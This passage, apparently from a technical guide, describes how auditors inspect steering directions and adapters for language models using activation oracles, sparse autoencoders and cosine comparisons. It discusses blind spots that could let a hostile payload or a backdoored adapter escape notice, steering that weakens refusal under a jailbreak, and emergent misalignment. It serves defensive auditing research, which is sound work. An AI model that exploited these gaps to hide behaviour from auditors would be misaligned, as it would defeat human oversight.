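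That small part had a large effect on what the model could report. In one test, the researchers told the model to think of an item in a category and then name it, and meanwhile swapped that item's vector for another's. Swapping only the part made of J-lens vectors put the new item in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. But naming an item is a narrow task, and the remainder could still change tone, refusal or reasoning without the word list showing it.

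### Activation oracles

An oracle can give its answer in sentences, so it can describe things that no single token names. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by training an adapter on the same model whose activations it would read. The auditor's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The placeholder is an ordinary question mark. As the oracle processes the prompt, software adds the vector to the residual stream at the placeholder, just after the second layer:

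h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This is the same operation as steering, except that the software sets the strength. It scales v to the length of the existing vector h, which is called *norm matching*. If h has length 50 and v has length 2, it multiplies v by 25. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h instead of adding to it, but activations at the placeholders then grew up to 100,000-fold during training. Norm matching lets one oracle accept vectors of very different lengths, but it also discards the length of v. An oracle therefore receives the same input for a direction at strength 1 and at strength 10, so it can't help with choosing a strength.

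The training set had about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the text just before or after the place an activation came from. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive or a statement was true. The last 64,000 were questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, such as what tone the assistant had been told to take. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one. All the vectors were activations that the base model had computed from some text, so the oracle never trained on steering directions.

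Most of the published results also concern ordinary activations. The standard test is a game called Taboo. Researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a secret word without writing it, and the oracle has to name the word from the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task with hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%.

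Only one of their main tests used difference vectors. They fine-tuned models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports tips, mixed with normal chat. They then ran the base and fine-tuned models on a harmless request for a joke, subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and gave the oracle the difference. An agent read ten of the oracle's descriptions and wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning, which a grader scored from 1 to 5. The average score was about 2, about the same as for the Activation Difference Lens, an existing method for reading such differences. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the topic, such as finance, but missed that the advice was bad. An auditor could similarly expect the oracle to identify the rough subject of a steering direction but miss what makes it harmful. However, this test compared two models on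 the same text, whereas difference-in-means compares two sets of texts in one model.

The evidence is more limited for the feature vectors of sparse autoencoders. An oracle can accept them as input, but Karvonen and colleagues got mixed results when they added feature descriptions to the training tasks, and they left the descriptions out.

### Accuracy and calibration

An oracle's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so an auditor needs to know how much to trust each answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word game, with 6,000 samples for each method. There were 20 possible words, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The paper compared free answers with *forced choice*, in which software computes the probability the oracle gives to each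 of the 20 words and picks the most probable one.

| Oracle | Correct in free text | Correct in forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Almost all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", often copying from the question. Forced choice found the right word in a third to a half of those samples. Generic answers are also a problem outside this game. Torrielli and colleagues cite work by Jakkli and colleagues on safety tasks, in which about half of the oracles' free answers were too vague to check.

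Asking the oracle how confident it is doesn't help. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. A better measure is how often the most common answer comes up when the same question is asked 20 times with some randomness. At the default setting, when a correct answer was randomly paired with an incorrect one, the correct answer had the higher agreement rate in 72 to 89% of pairs, depending on the oracle. A useless score would give 50%. Forced choice did best, at 92 to 96%. Among the more confident half of the forced-choice answers, at least nine in ten were right on every oracle.

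To test an unfamiliar direction, an auditor could list 20 traits, including the one on the label, and have the oracle score each. One trait will always score highest, even if the true one is missing from the list, so the auditor should also run the method on several random vectors and see how confident those answers are. The auditor could also build a few directions with known traits and check that the oracle identifies them. Torrielli and colleagues needed only five secret words with known answers to tune the agreement method, although nobody has shown that their calibration carries over from activations to steering directions.

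Accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle found the secret word 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% of the time with activations from the middle. Torrielli and colleagues could pick the best layer, but a published steering direction comes with a fixed layer, and the oracle may be inaccurate at that layer.

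### Blind spots that come from training

One might expect an oracle to read an adapted model better after training on that model's own activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and trained a separate oracle on each copy. Among models that gave hints freely, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model that hid a different word managed 71%, and those trained on a model that hid the same word only 35%. (The 94% is much higher than the 41% above for an oracle of the same size, but Bersia and Gaintseva used fewer words and activations from whole responses, many of them hints.)

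The oracle's blind spot depended on which model it was trained on. When a single model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a leaf model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and an oracle trained on a moon model did the reverse. The information did reach the oracle. A simple classifier could identify the hidden word from the oracle's activations, and switching off the oracle's adapter in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability. Training may teach the oracle to leave out a concept that is present in every example, because such a concept never helps to tell one answer from another.

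The effect was much smaller for models that refused to discuss their word, which were hard for every oracle. The experiment also covers only one model size. Still, an auditor has good reason to use an oracle trained on the unmodified base model. Even that oracle could miss traits that the base model almost always shows, such as politeness, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Treating a description as a hypothesis

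Even an accurate reading describes what a vector resembles, which may differ from what it does when added at a particular layer and strength. A direction that a lens associates with "refuse" and "cannot" might make the model refuse requests, or might only make it talk about refusal. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low. The description is therefore a hypothesis about the direction's effect, which you can test by running the model with the direction added.

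Suppose an oracle describes a direction as "formal legal language". The auditor predicts that the direction will make everyday answers sound more like legal documents, and writes 40 test prompts that are unrelated to law and weren't used to produce the description. The model answers each prompt with and without the direction, applied at the maker's layer and strength. A judge who doesn't know which answer was steered picks the one in each pair that sounds more legal. If the direction had no such effect, the judge would have only about a 4% chance of picking the steered answer at least 26 times out of 40.

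A description can pass this test and still be too broad. For example, "more detailed" would fit the many directions that lengthen answers. To check that a description is specific, the auditor can show the judge the same pairs of answers with five descriptions, four of them from other directions, and ask which best explains the difference. A judge guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. The auditor should also repeat the sweep's control with random directions.

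The auditor can also test whether the word list covers the part of the direction that most affects behaviour. The auditor splits v into a sum of J-lens vectors and a remainder, as Gurnee and colleagues did, rescales both to the length of v, and steers with each separately. If the remainder produces most of the change in behaviour, the list doesn't describe the direction's main effect, even if its words look sensible.

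No published test appears to cover a steering direction designed to mislead a lens or an oracle. The secret-word models hide their word from users, but they weren't trained to hide it from an oracle, and the blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found came from the oracle's training, not an attacker. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested lenses on backdoored fine-tunes meant to evade detection, but those are changes to a model's weights rather than steering directions. Oracles' measured accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well they would read a direction from a hostile maker. A harmless-looking word list is not a good reason to shorten the behavioural sweep, though an alarming one is still worth following up with extra prompts.

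## Decomposing a direction into sparse autoencoder features

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) approximates an internal vector as a sum of *features*, which are directions from a large learned dictionary. It gives the amount of each feature, which an activation oracle's sentences do not. Many features match concepts that have no single token, such as hesitation in the middle of a line of reasoning, whereas a lens can describe a direction only in single tokens. The auditor can also subtract the sum from the original vector to measure what the features leave out. However, applying an SAE to a steering direction in the obvious way gives a nearly meaningless list of features, so most of the effort goes into getting the amounts right.

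### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE on one model's activations, usually at one layer. Its encoder turns an activation a into a list of feature amounts z, and its decoder turns the amounts back into an approximation â:

z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z has one entry per feature, and there are many more features than numbers in a. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in the residual stream, and the biases b_enc and b_dec are constants learned in training. The function σ replaces negative values with zero, and in many recent SAEs it also replaces small positive values with zero. Each entry of z is therefore either zero, meaning the feature is absent, or positive.

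Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the standard training objective, which the SAE minimises:

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the amounts, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A public SAE for layer 14 of Google's Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features, with an average of 173 active per token.

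The features come without labels, so a language model usually reads the texts that activate a feature most and drafts a short description. A test then measures how well the description predicts which other texts activate the feature. A good score does not show what adding the feature to the residual stream will do. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared their interpretability with how well their features steered. The rank correlation was only 0.30, so in a random pair of SAEs the more interpretable one steered better about 65% of the time. When they selected the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions, the correlation fell to about zero.

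The SAE has to match both the base model and the direction's layer. If nobody has published a suitable one, the auditor has to train it. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained nine SAEs for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in about 72 GPU-hours, or about eight per SAE.

### Why the encoder misreads a direction

The simplest method is to give the encoder v instead of a and see which features are active. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) tried this on task vectors, which are steering directions that make a model do a task such as giving antonyms. On the first Gemma 2B model, more than ten features were active on average, and most were unrelated to the task. The reconstructed vector also had noticeably less effect than the original.

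Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, worked out why. They made a difference-in-means direction for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, and gave it to the SAE for layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. Then they gave the same SAE a vector of zeros. Four of the five most active features were the same:

| Feature | Corrigibility direction | Zero vector |
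|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

A zero vector's features come entirely from the encoder's bias, so most of the corrigibility list comes from the bias too. Features 4888 and 15603 also ranked first and second for the other six behaviours that Mayne and colleagues tested, including sycophancy and refusal. An auditor who trusted these lists would conclude that all seven directions do much the same thing.

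The bias dominates because ordinary activations share a large component that doesn't depend on the text. This component is strongly negative along feature 4888, and the SAE has learned a positive bias of about 86 to cancel it. Difference-in-means removes the component, so when the encoder receives v, the bias has nothing to cancel and switches the feature on.

Steering directions are also much shorter than ordinary activations, but stretching them first doesn't help, because it corrects the length without restoring the constant part. The corrigibility direction v itself contributes only 95.04 − 89.06 = 5.98 to the reading of feature 4888. If the auditor makes v ten times longer, its contribution grows to 59.8 and the reading to about 149, whereas an ordinary activation would give a reading close to zero.

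The encoder also sets every negative feature amount to zero. A difference-in-means direction should contain negative amounts of any feature that is more common in the texts without the trait. Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts were more active on the negative set. For each of the seven behaviours, 44 to 58 of the 100 features that differed most between the two sets were negative.

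The lost amounts can reappear under another name, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose an SAE has two features, f1 = (1, 0) and f2 = (−0.8, 0.6), no biases, and an encoder that takes the inner product of its input with each feature. Someone publishes the direction v = (−1, 0), which is exactly minus f1. The encoder computes

f1 · v = 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = −1, which σ replaces with 0

f2 · v = (−0.8) × (−1) + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8

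The list contains only f2, with a coefficient of 0.8. If f1 stands for formal language and f2 for jokes, the auditor would mistake a direction that removes formality for one that adds jokes. The reconstruction 0.8 × f2 = (−0.64, 0.48) leaves an error of (−0.36, −0.48), which accounts for 36% of v's squared length.

Mayne and colleagues found the same error in the corrigibility direction. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones, so its coefficient in the direction should be negative. The encoder set that coefficient to zero and instead activated feature 3517, which is rarely active on either set of prompts. The two features point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.82.

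There may be no single correct list, because a direction's effect on the features can depend on the activation it is added to. If the residual stream in the example is (2, 0), adding v gives (1, 0), so f1 falls from 2 to 1 and f2 stays at zero. If the residual stream is (0, 0), adding v gives (−1, 0), so f1 stays at zero and f2 rises to 0.8. Measured by the SAE's features, the same direction makes formal text less formal and neutral text more jocular. Mayne and colleagues left open whether the model's behaviour differs in the same way.

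### Computing the amounts without the encoder

Even when the encoder fails, the decoder's columns remain a usable dictionary. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) distinguishes learning a dictionary from *sparse approximation*, which means finding a few dictionary entries whose weighted sum comes close to a given vector. It calls SAEs weak at the second task and replaces the encoder with an older algorithm, *gradient pursuit*. Lewis Smith explains the algorithm in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), a collection of notes by interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind. With d₁, d₂ and so on as the dictionary's directions, and every weight wᵢ starting at zero, the steps are:

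1. Compute the residual r = v − Σ wᵢdᵢ, the part of v that the current sum leaves unexplained.
2. Take the inner product of r with every direction in the dictionary, and select the direction with the largest one.
3. For all directions selected so far, compute gᵢ = dᵢ · r and c = Σ gᵢdᵢ. Add s · gᵢ to each weight, where s = (c · r) / (c · c) is the step size that shrinks the residual most.
4. Replace any negative weight with zero, and repeat from step 1 until the sum has the desired number of features.

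This calculation has no bias term, so a vector of zeros gives an empty list. But step 4 still discards negative amounts. In the two-dimensional example, the algorithm selects f2, because 0.8 is larger than −1, and stops at the same wrong answer as the encoder. To allow negative amounts, the auditor selects by absolute value in step 2 and omits step 4. The algorithm then selects f1 with a weight of −1, and the residual is zero.

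Smith found that, on ordinary activations, gradient pursuit preserved the model's performance better than the encoder did with the same number of features. The two methods agreed well on strongly active features but hardly at all on weak ones, so the weak features in any list deserve little trust.

The best evidence for negative weights comes from a model that takes images as well as text. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) made 50 difference-in-means directions, each from two classes of pictures. They then searched a dictionary of about 32,000 features for a small set whose weighted sum approximated each direction, allowing both positive and negative weights. Fewer than 100 features approximated a direction well, while random vectors were much harder to approximate. Sums of 20 features steered about as well as the original directions. The features with positive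 weights were active on pictures of the target class, and those with negative weights were active on pictures of the other class. A behaviour such as sycophancy may not decompose as neatly, because it is much less definite than a pizza or a lion.

Task vectors were harder to decompose. In *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning*, a second decomposition method also failed to preserve a vector's effect with only a few features. The researchers had more success when they started with the encoder's feature amounts and adjusted them by optimisation. The resulting vectors worked about as well as the originals up to layer 14, and they led the researchers to features that specifically represent carrying out a task.

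### Decomposing the texts before subtracting

Mayne and colleagues propose another repair, which is to run the encoder on the activations that went into the direction and subtract afterwards. The amount of feature i is then

cᵢ = (average zᵢ on texts with the trait) − (average zᵢ on texts without it)

The encoder now receives only real activations, so its biases work as intended, and cᵢ can be negative. However, the SAE makes reconstruction errors on both sets of texts, and these errors can add up.

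Conmy and Nanda, in another of the Google DeepMind notes, had already tried this on GPT-2 XL. Their direction was the difference between the sentence "I talk about weddings constantly" and the same sentence with "do not" inserted. The version rebuilt from SAE features steered notably worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. A vector built only from the features of the positive sentence that they could interpret was much worse. They also built a vector from the positive sentence's ten strongest features, and it improved drastically when they included three to five features that were active only on the negative sentence. They couldn't explain why these mattered so much. An auditor who reads only the features that match the label could therefore miss others that the direction depends on.

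Without the maker's texts, an auditor could write new ones for the labelled trait, but the resulting list would describe the auditor's contrast and not the file. An alternative that needs only the file is to run the base model on ordinary prompts and encode each activation h twice, with and without the direction:

Δz = z(h + αv) − z(h)

This calculation keeps the constant part of the activation, allows decreases as well as increases, and uses the maker's recommended strength. Averaging separately over each kind of prompt would show whether the list depends on context. Mayne and colleagues did not test this calculation, and a large α may take h + αv outside the range the SAE can handle. The auditor should therefore try it first on directions with known effects.

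### Training a small SAE on differences

If the two sets of texts are available, the auditor can instead train a new SAE on the differences between their activations. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, using a method they call *Steering Vector Dissection*. They ran thousands of prompts and answers from each set through the model and recorded the activation at every answer token. They paired each activation from the positive set with the most similar one from a batch of the negative set, and subtracted. Then they trained an SAE on these differences. It had only 16 features, with about four active at a time, and no decoder bias. Because this SAE was trained only on differences, the missing constant part causes no trouble. Its features can also represent a decrease in something as easily as an increase.

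The researchers named each feature by its effect. They steered the model with each feature alone while it answered ten instructions, and a language model described how the answers differed from unsteered ones. A judge then scored, from 0 to 2, how well answers to 128 more instructions matched the description. The researchers kept features that scored above 1 on average, were relevant to the positive texts and did not duplicate one another.

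They tested two models, with two layers in each and two pairs of datasets, for eight settings in total. Between two and seven of the 16 features survived in each setting, for a total of 36. When they started from 16 randomly chosen differences instead, the total was only 13. In seven of the eight settings, the surviving features had a more consistent effect from prompt to prompt than the whole direction did. One direction, made from answers about medical research minus general answers, split into features for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease.

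A direction made from the difference between unsafe and safe answers might be labelled "unsafe", but in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B it mainly made the model talk about cyberattacks. The small SAE found separate features in that layer for cyberattacks, explosives, human trafficking and misinformation.

The 16 features covered most of each direction. Hiramatsu and colleagues scaled each whole direction to the length of the training differences and passed it through its own SAE. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, which leaves about 8% of the squared length unexplained (1 − 0.96²) if each reconstruction is scaled to fit best. In the earlier layer of both models, removing one component from a direction changed the model's behaviour as expected from the component's description, but in the later layer it had little effect.

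The method needs thousands of examples from both sets, so it suits directions whose makers publish their data. The list of features also depends on the random seed and the size of the SAE. A second seed gave similar but not identical features, and in one setting an SAE with 128 features yielded 33 usable ones instead of seven. Language models did all the naming and scoring, without human ratings to check them against.

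### How much one dictionary can show

Even a correct decomposition can involve many features. Yap's directions for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model changed how it behaved as an agent, such as whether it acted by itself or asked the user first. In the direction for autonomy, 48 of the SAE's 16,384 features accounted for half of the squared norm, 147 for 80%, and 315 for 95%. Someone who read only the names of the top 20 features would therefore miss more than half of the direction's squared norm.

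A direction from an outside file would probably be less concentrated, because Yap built each direction entirely from the dictionary's own features. Yap trained a classifier to recognise the trait from SAE features, then summed the decoder columns, weighted by the classifier. Concentration also doesn't show that a direction works. Only 83 features accounted for half of the risk-taking direction's squared norm, and its classifier predicted the trait about as well as the one for eagerness to use tools. The tool-use direction made the model use more tools, but the risk-taking direction suppressed the model's usual behaviour without producing bolder actions.

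A different SAE might give a different list. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when only the random seed differed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also notes that an SAE's features are not guaranteed to form a complete list.

An SAE's training text also affects how well it can decompose a direction. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, SAEs trained on web text could not decompose a small chat model's refusal direction into a short sum of interpretable features. Their closest single feature was also worse at steering refusal than the direction itself. Training a new SAE on chat data fixed this. An auditor should therefore prefer an SAE trained on text similar to what the model will handle in its intended use. A feature also deserves more trust if a second SAE has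 a similar one.

### Reading an adapter through its activations

The change an adapter makes depends on the input, so there is generally no single vector to decompose. With rank 1, A has one row and B has one column, so Ax is a single number m, and the adapter adds m times the fixed vector B to the matrix's output. It therefore works like a steering direction whose strength m changes from token to token. Recording m while the model reads text shows when each part of the adapter acts.

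In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) did this with an adapter for Qwen2.5-32B. They trained it on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and it closed 73 to 90% of the gap between the base model and full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks. The adapter changes seven matrices in each of 64 layers, which gives 448 values of m at every token. They gave a language model the 64 passages where each value was most active, and the model found a single clear meaning for only 22% of the values.

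The researchers then trained an SAE on the whole list of 448 numbers, with 16 features active at a time. About 2,000 features remained in use after training. The same language model found a single clear meaning for 62% of them and a broad but consistent one for another 22%. Some were active on "Hmm" in the middle of reasoning, and others on mathematical symbols or on the word "is" in a definition. An auditor who had not seen the adapter's label could tell from such a list that it responds to mathematical reasoning.

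To find which parts of the adapter affect the model's predictions most, Ward and colleagues set the values of m to zero in one layer or matrix at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. They changed most for layers 44, 45, 46 and 62. Zeroing m in the MLPs, which process each token separately, had a larger effect than zeroing it in attention.

These features describe when the adapter acts, but not what effect it has. When the researchers steered the model with the adapter's directions, the results were inconclusive, and visible effects required steering at more than 50 times the size of normal activations. The descriptions also come from the adapter's own training texts. An auditor would normally have to use other texts, and if a backdoor's trigger never appears in them, the SAE has no examples to learn a trigger feature from.

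Most published adapters also have a higher rank. A rank-16 adapter on the same matrices would give 16 × 448 = 7,168 numbers per token. Within each matrix, those numbers would depend on which of many equivalent pairs A and B the maker stored. With rank 1, the only ambiguity is the size and sign of m.

### Checking the list and the remainder

Any decomposition leaves a remainder, which the auditor can compute exactly:

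e = v − Σ wᵢdᵢ

unexplained share = ‖e‖² / ‖v‖²

The unexplained share is meaningful only when compared with the share for random vectors, because a dictionary of thousands of directions can approximate any vector if the sum includes enough of them. If 50 features leave 20% of v unexplained but 70% of a typical random vector, the dictionary fits v. If both shares are 20%, the list of features is not informative about v in particular. The auditor can also decide in advance how large an unexplained share is acceptable. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a method of this kind for an image model. The method applies SAE-based steering only when the unexplained share is low enough and otherwise leaves the model alone.

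As with a sum of J-lens vectors, the auditor should also steer with the sum Σ wᵢdᵢ in place of v, using the same behavioural sweep and strength. If the sum has a much weaker effect than v, or lacks one of v's side effects, the list of features is missing something important.

The auditor can then test individual features by removing them. For a feature direction d of length 1, the reduced direction is

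v′ = v − (v · d) d

If a feature's name is right, v′ should lose the effect the name describes and keep most of the others. Conmy and Nanda used this formula to remove two features from their wedding direction, which then steered better. Both features were for space characters that they had added only as padding.

Removing a feature can mislead when features overlap. In the two-dimensional example, removing f2 from v leaves (−0.36, −0.48), so the direction loses 64% of its push against f1. Answers would become more formal again, and the auditor might take this as proof that f2 was responsible. But removing f1 leaves nothing, so f1 is the better explanation. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with any features that point in similar or opposite directions.

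These checks matter most when the maker may be hostile. If the dictionary cannot represent a harmful component, that component would be left in the remainder, and the feature list could look harmless. The remainder can be sizable even when the unexplained share is small, because the share is measured in squared length. If the share is 10%, the remainder is √0.1 ≈ 32% as long as v. A small part of a vector can also produce most of a particular effect, as in the item-naming test by Gurnee and colleagues. Dictionaries can miss safety-relevant directions even when nobody is trying to hide them, as when the web-text SAEs could not represent the refusal direction.

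No published test appears to cover a direction with a payload hidden in the remainder, so nobody knows how often an SAE audit would catch one. However, the maker cannot hide the remainder itself. Once the auditor has computed the remainder, e, they can run it through the behavioural sweep like any other direction, at the length it has inside v and at the maker's strength. Any effect it has is missing from the feature list. Finding no effect is weaker evidence, because e may act differently when the rest of v is present, so the sweep of the whole direction is still necessary.

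## Comparing a direction with known ones and forecasting its side effects

An auditor who already has directions for refusal, sycophancy and other traits can check whether an unfamiliar direction points the same way as any of them. The comparison takes almost no compute. People often use it as a safety check, assuming that a direction unrelated to refusal won't affect refusal, but experiments have given mixed results on how far that assumption holds.

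### Cosine similarity and a library of known directions

The usual measure is *cosine similarity*:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Steering strength doesn't affect it, because the formula divides by both lengths. The square of the cosine is the share of v's squared length that lies along u, so a cosine of 0.3 means a share of only 9%.

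The auditor builds the library from the base model, at the same layer as the unfamiliar direction, because the same coordinates can mean different things in another model or layer. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses a library of 53 traits to audit open models. The researchers made each direction by difference-in-means, using the model's answers when told to show the trait and when told to avoid it. The method for making these *persona vectors* comes partly from a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues. An auditor would add a refusal direction and test that each direction in the library steers its own trait, since a fifth to a third of those made by Ong and colleagues failed to do so.

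*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports typical cosines of −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model between a persona direction and the refusal direction at layer 20. Cosines with a random direction stayed within ±0.05. Steering towards this persona therefore also pushes against refusal, although only 3% of the persona direction's squared length lies along the refusal direction in the Llama model and 8% in the Qwen model.

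### How large a cosine chance produces

Suppose u is a random unit vector in d dimensions. If the first axis points along v, the cosine between u and v is u's first coordinate. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. With d = 4096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and 95% of random directions have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03. An auditor who compares a direction with 53 traits should expect at least one cosine outside that range by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the threshold for the cosine's absolute value has to rise from 0.03 to about 0.05.

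This baseline assumes that directions are spread evenly over all d dimensions, but in real models they are not. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 between activations for unrelated questions in several Qwen models. The size of the problem depends on the model. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found a substantial bias in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX but a much smaller one in Llama 2.

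Difference-in-means subtracts the part that all activations share, but what remains still varies much more along some axes than along others. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal, chance cosines have a standard deviation of roughly

√(tr Σ²) / tr Σ

With equal variance along every axis, this gives 1/√d again. If nearly all the variance is spread evenly over 100 of 4,096 dimensions, it gives about 0.1, more than six times as large. A cosine of 0.1 would then be common by chance, although it would seem almost impossible under the 1/√d baseline.

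One correction is to rescale the axes before comparing, which is called *whitening*. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses the formula

cos_w(u, v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √( (uᵀΣ⁻¹u)(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) )

If two dimensions have variances of 100 and 1, the directions u = (10, 1) and v = (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine of (100 − 1) / 101 = 0.98. Whitening divides the first product by 100 and the second by 1, so the numerator becomes 1 − 1 = 0 and the cosine is 0. The two directions agree only along the first dimension, where the variance is high.

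The researchers estimated Σ from 600 activations of the base model, half from harmful prompts and half from ordinary ones, and added 0.001 to each diagonal entry to make the matrix invertible. For the two directions they studied, the whitened cosine fell from 0.47 at the first layer to almost zero at layers 9 and 10, and reached −0.23 at layer 30. Comparing the directions at the wrong layer could therefore have suggested the opposite relationship.

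The auditor can also measure chance directly by splitting ordinary texts at random into two groups and subtracting one group's mean activation from the other's. The resulting direction represents no trait but still reflects the uneven spread of the model's activations. The cosines between a few hundred such directions and the refusal direction show how large a cosine has to be to exceed what chance usually produces.

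### Comparing an adapter

An adapter has no single direction, but the auditor can measure how far it moves the model's activations on average. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, run the same prompts through the base and adapted models and compute

s = average over prompts of [ average over the prompt's tokens of (h_adapted − h_base) ]

Averaging within each prompt first prevents long prompts from dominating. The auditor then projects s onto each known trait direction. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks models during training in this way. With t as a trait direction of length 1 and h̄_base as the base model's mean activation, the score is

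p = (s · t) / ‖h̄_base‖

Dividing by the length of h̄_base makes scores comparable between models, whose typical activation lengths differed by a factor of about 80. The researchers used activations instead of written answers partly because a model may answer differently when it is being evaluated.

Adding an adapter's average shift to the original model can reproduce much of what the adapter does, though not exactly. Cao and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, a narrow task known to make models misbehave more broadly. They then added its average shift to the original model at a strength of 3. The steered model gave coherent harmful answers more often than the original in all 16 categories they tested. Its overall rate was even higher than the adapted model's, but the added shift was three times the one the adapter itself causes. The steered model also sometimes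 complied where the adapted one refused.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) measured the same thing inside the adapted layers. When the researchers replaced each adapter's varying output with its average, adapters trained on four traits kept 88% of their effect. When they subtracted the average and left only the variation, 33% remained. These figures total more than 100%, so the effects of the average and the variation overlap. The average hardly depended on the prompts used to estimate it, so an auditor can probably write their own prompts.

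These adapters are the easy case because they act on nearly every input. Suppose a backdoored adapter shifts the activations by a length of 20 on one prompt in 500 and does nothing otherwise. Its average shift has length 20 / 500 = 0.04, which would be too small to notice if the adapter also had any ordinary effect.

Fine-tuning also moves models in a common direction, whatever it teaches them. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared the shifts of 24 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairwise cosines were positive, even for traits with opposite behaviour, and one shared axis accounted for about 52% of each shift's length. If two shifts are otherwise unrelated, that axis alone gives them a cosine of 0.52² = 0.27, about 17 times the standard deviation of the simple baseline. An auditor can reduce this overestimate of similarity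 by subtracting the average shift of several harmless adapters for the same base model before computing any cosines.

### How well similarity predicts side effects

The best evidence for the refusal check comes from *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, which covers six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For each steering direction, the researchers measured how quickly the model's answers to harmful requests became unsafe as the strength increased. Each request included a simple jailbreak, an instruction to begin the answer with a set sentence. In five of the six models, the steering direction's cosine with the refusal direction explained 85 to 91% of the differences between directions, but the smallest model showed no relationship. Directions for sycophancy and self-awareness pointed against refusal and made the models less safe. On the largest model, a cosine lower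 by 0.1 went with about 19 percentage points more unsafe answers per unit of strength. The researchers chose this jailbreak for the analysis because its effect was clearest.

Ong and colleagues got a very different result from their matrix of side effects among 67 behaviours. They held out one behaviour at a time, fitted a straight line from cosine to side effect on the others, and used the line to predict the held-out effects. They scored the predictions with

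R² = 1 − Σ (M − M̂)² / Σ (M − M̄)²

where M is a measured effect, M̂ its prediction and M̄ the average effect. Cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance on the smaller Gemma 3 model, 1% on the larger one and 19% on Qwen2.5-7B. Whitening raised the Gemma figures to 22% and 23% but made Qwen's worse. An auditor would need to know the side effects already to tell which version to use.

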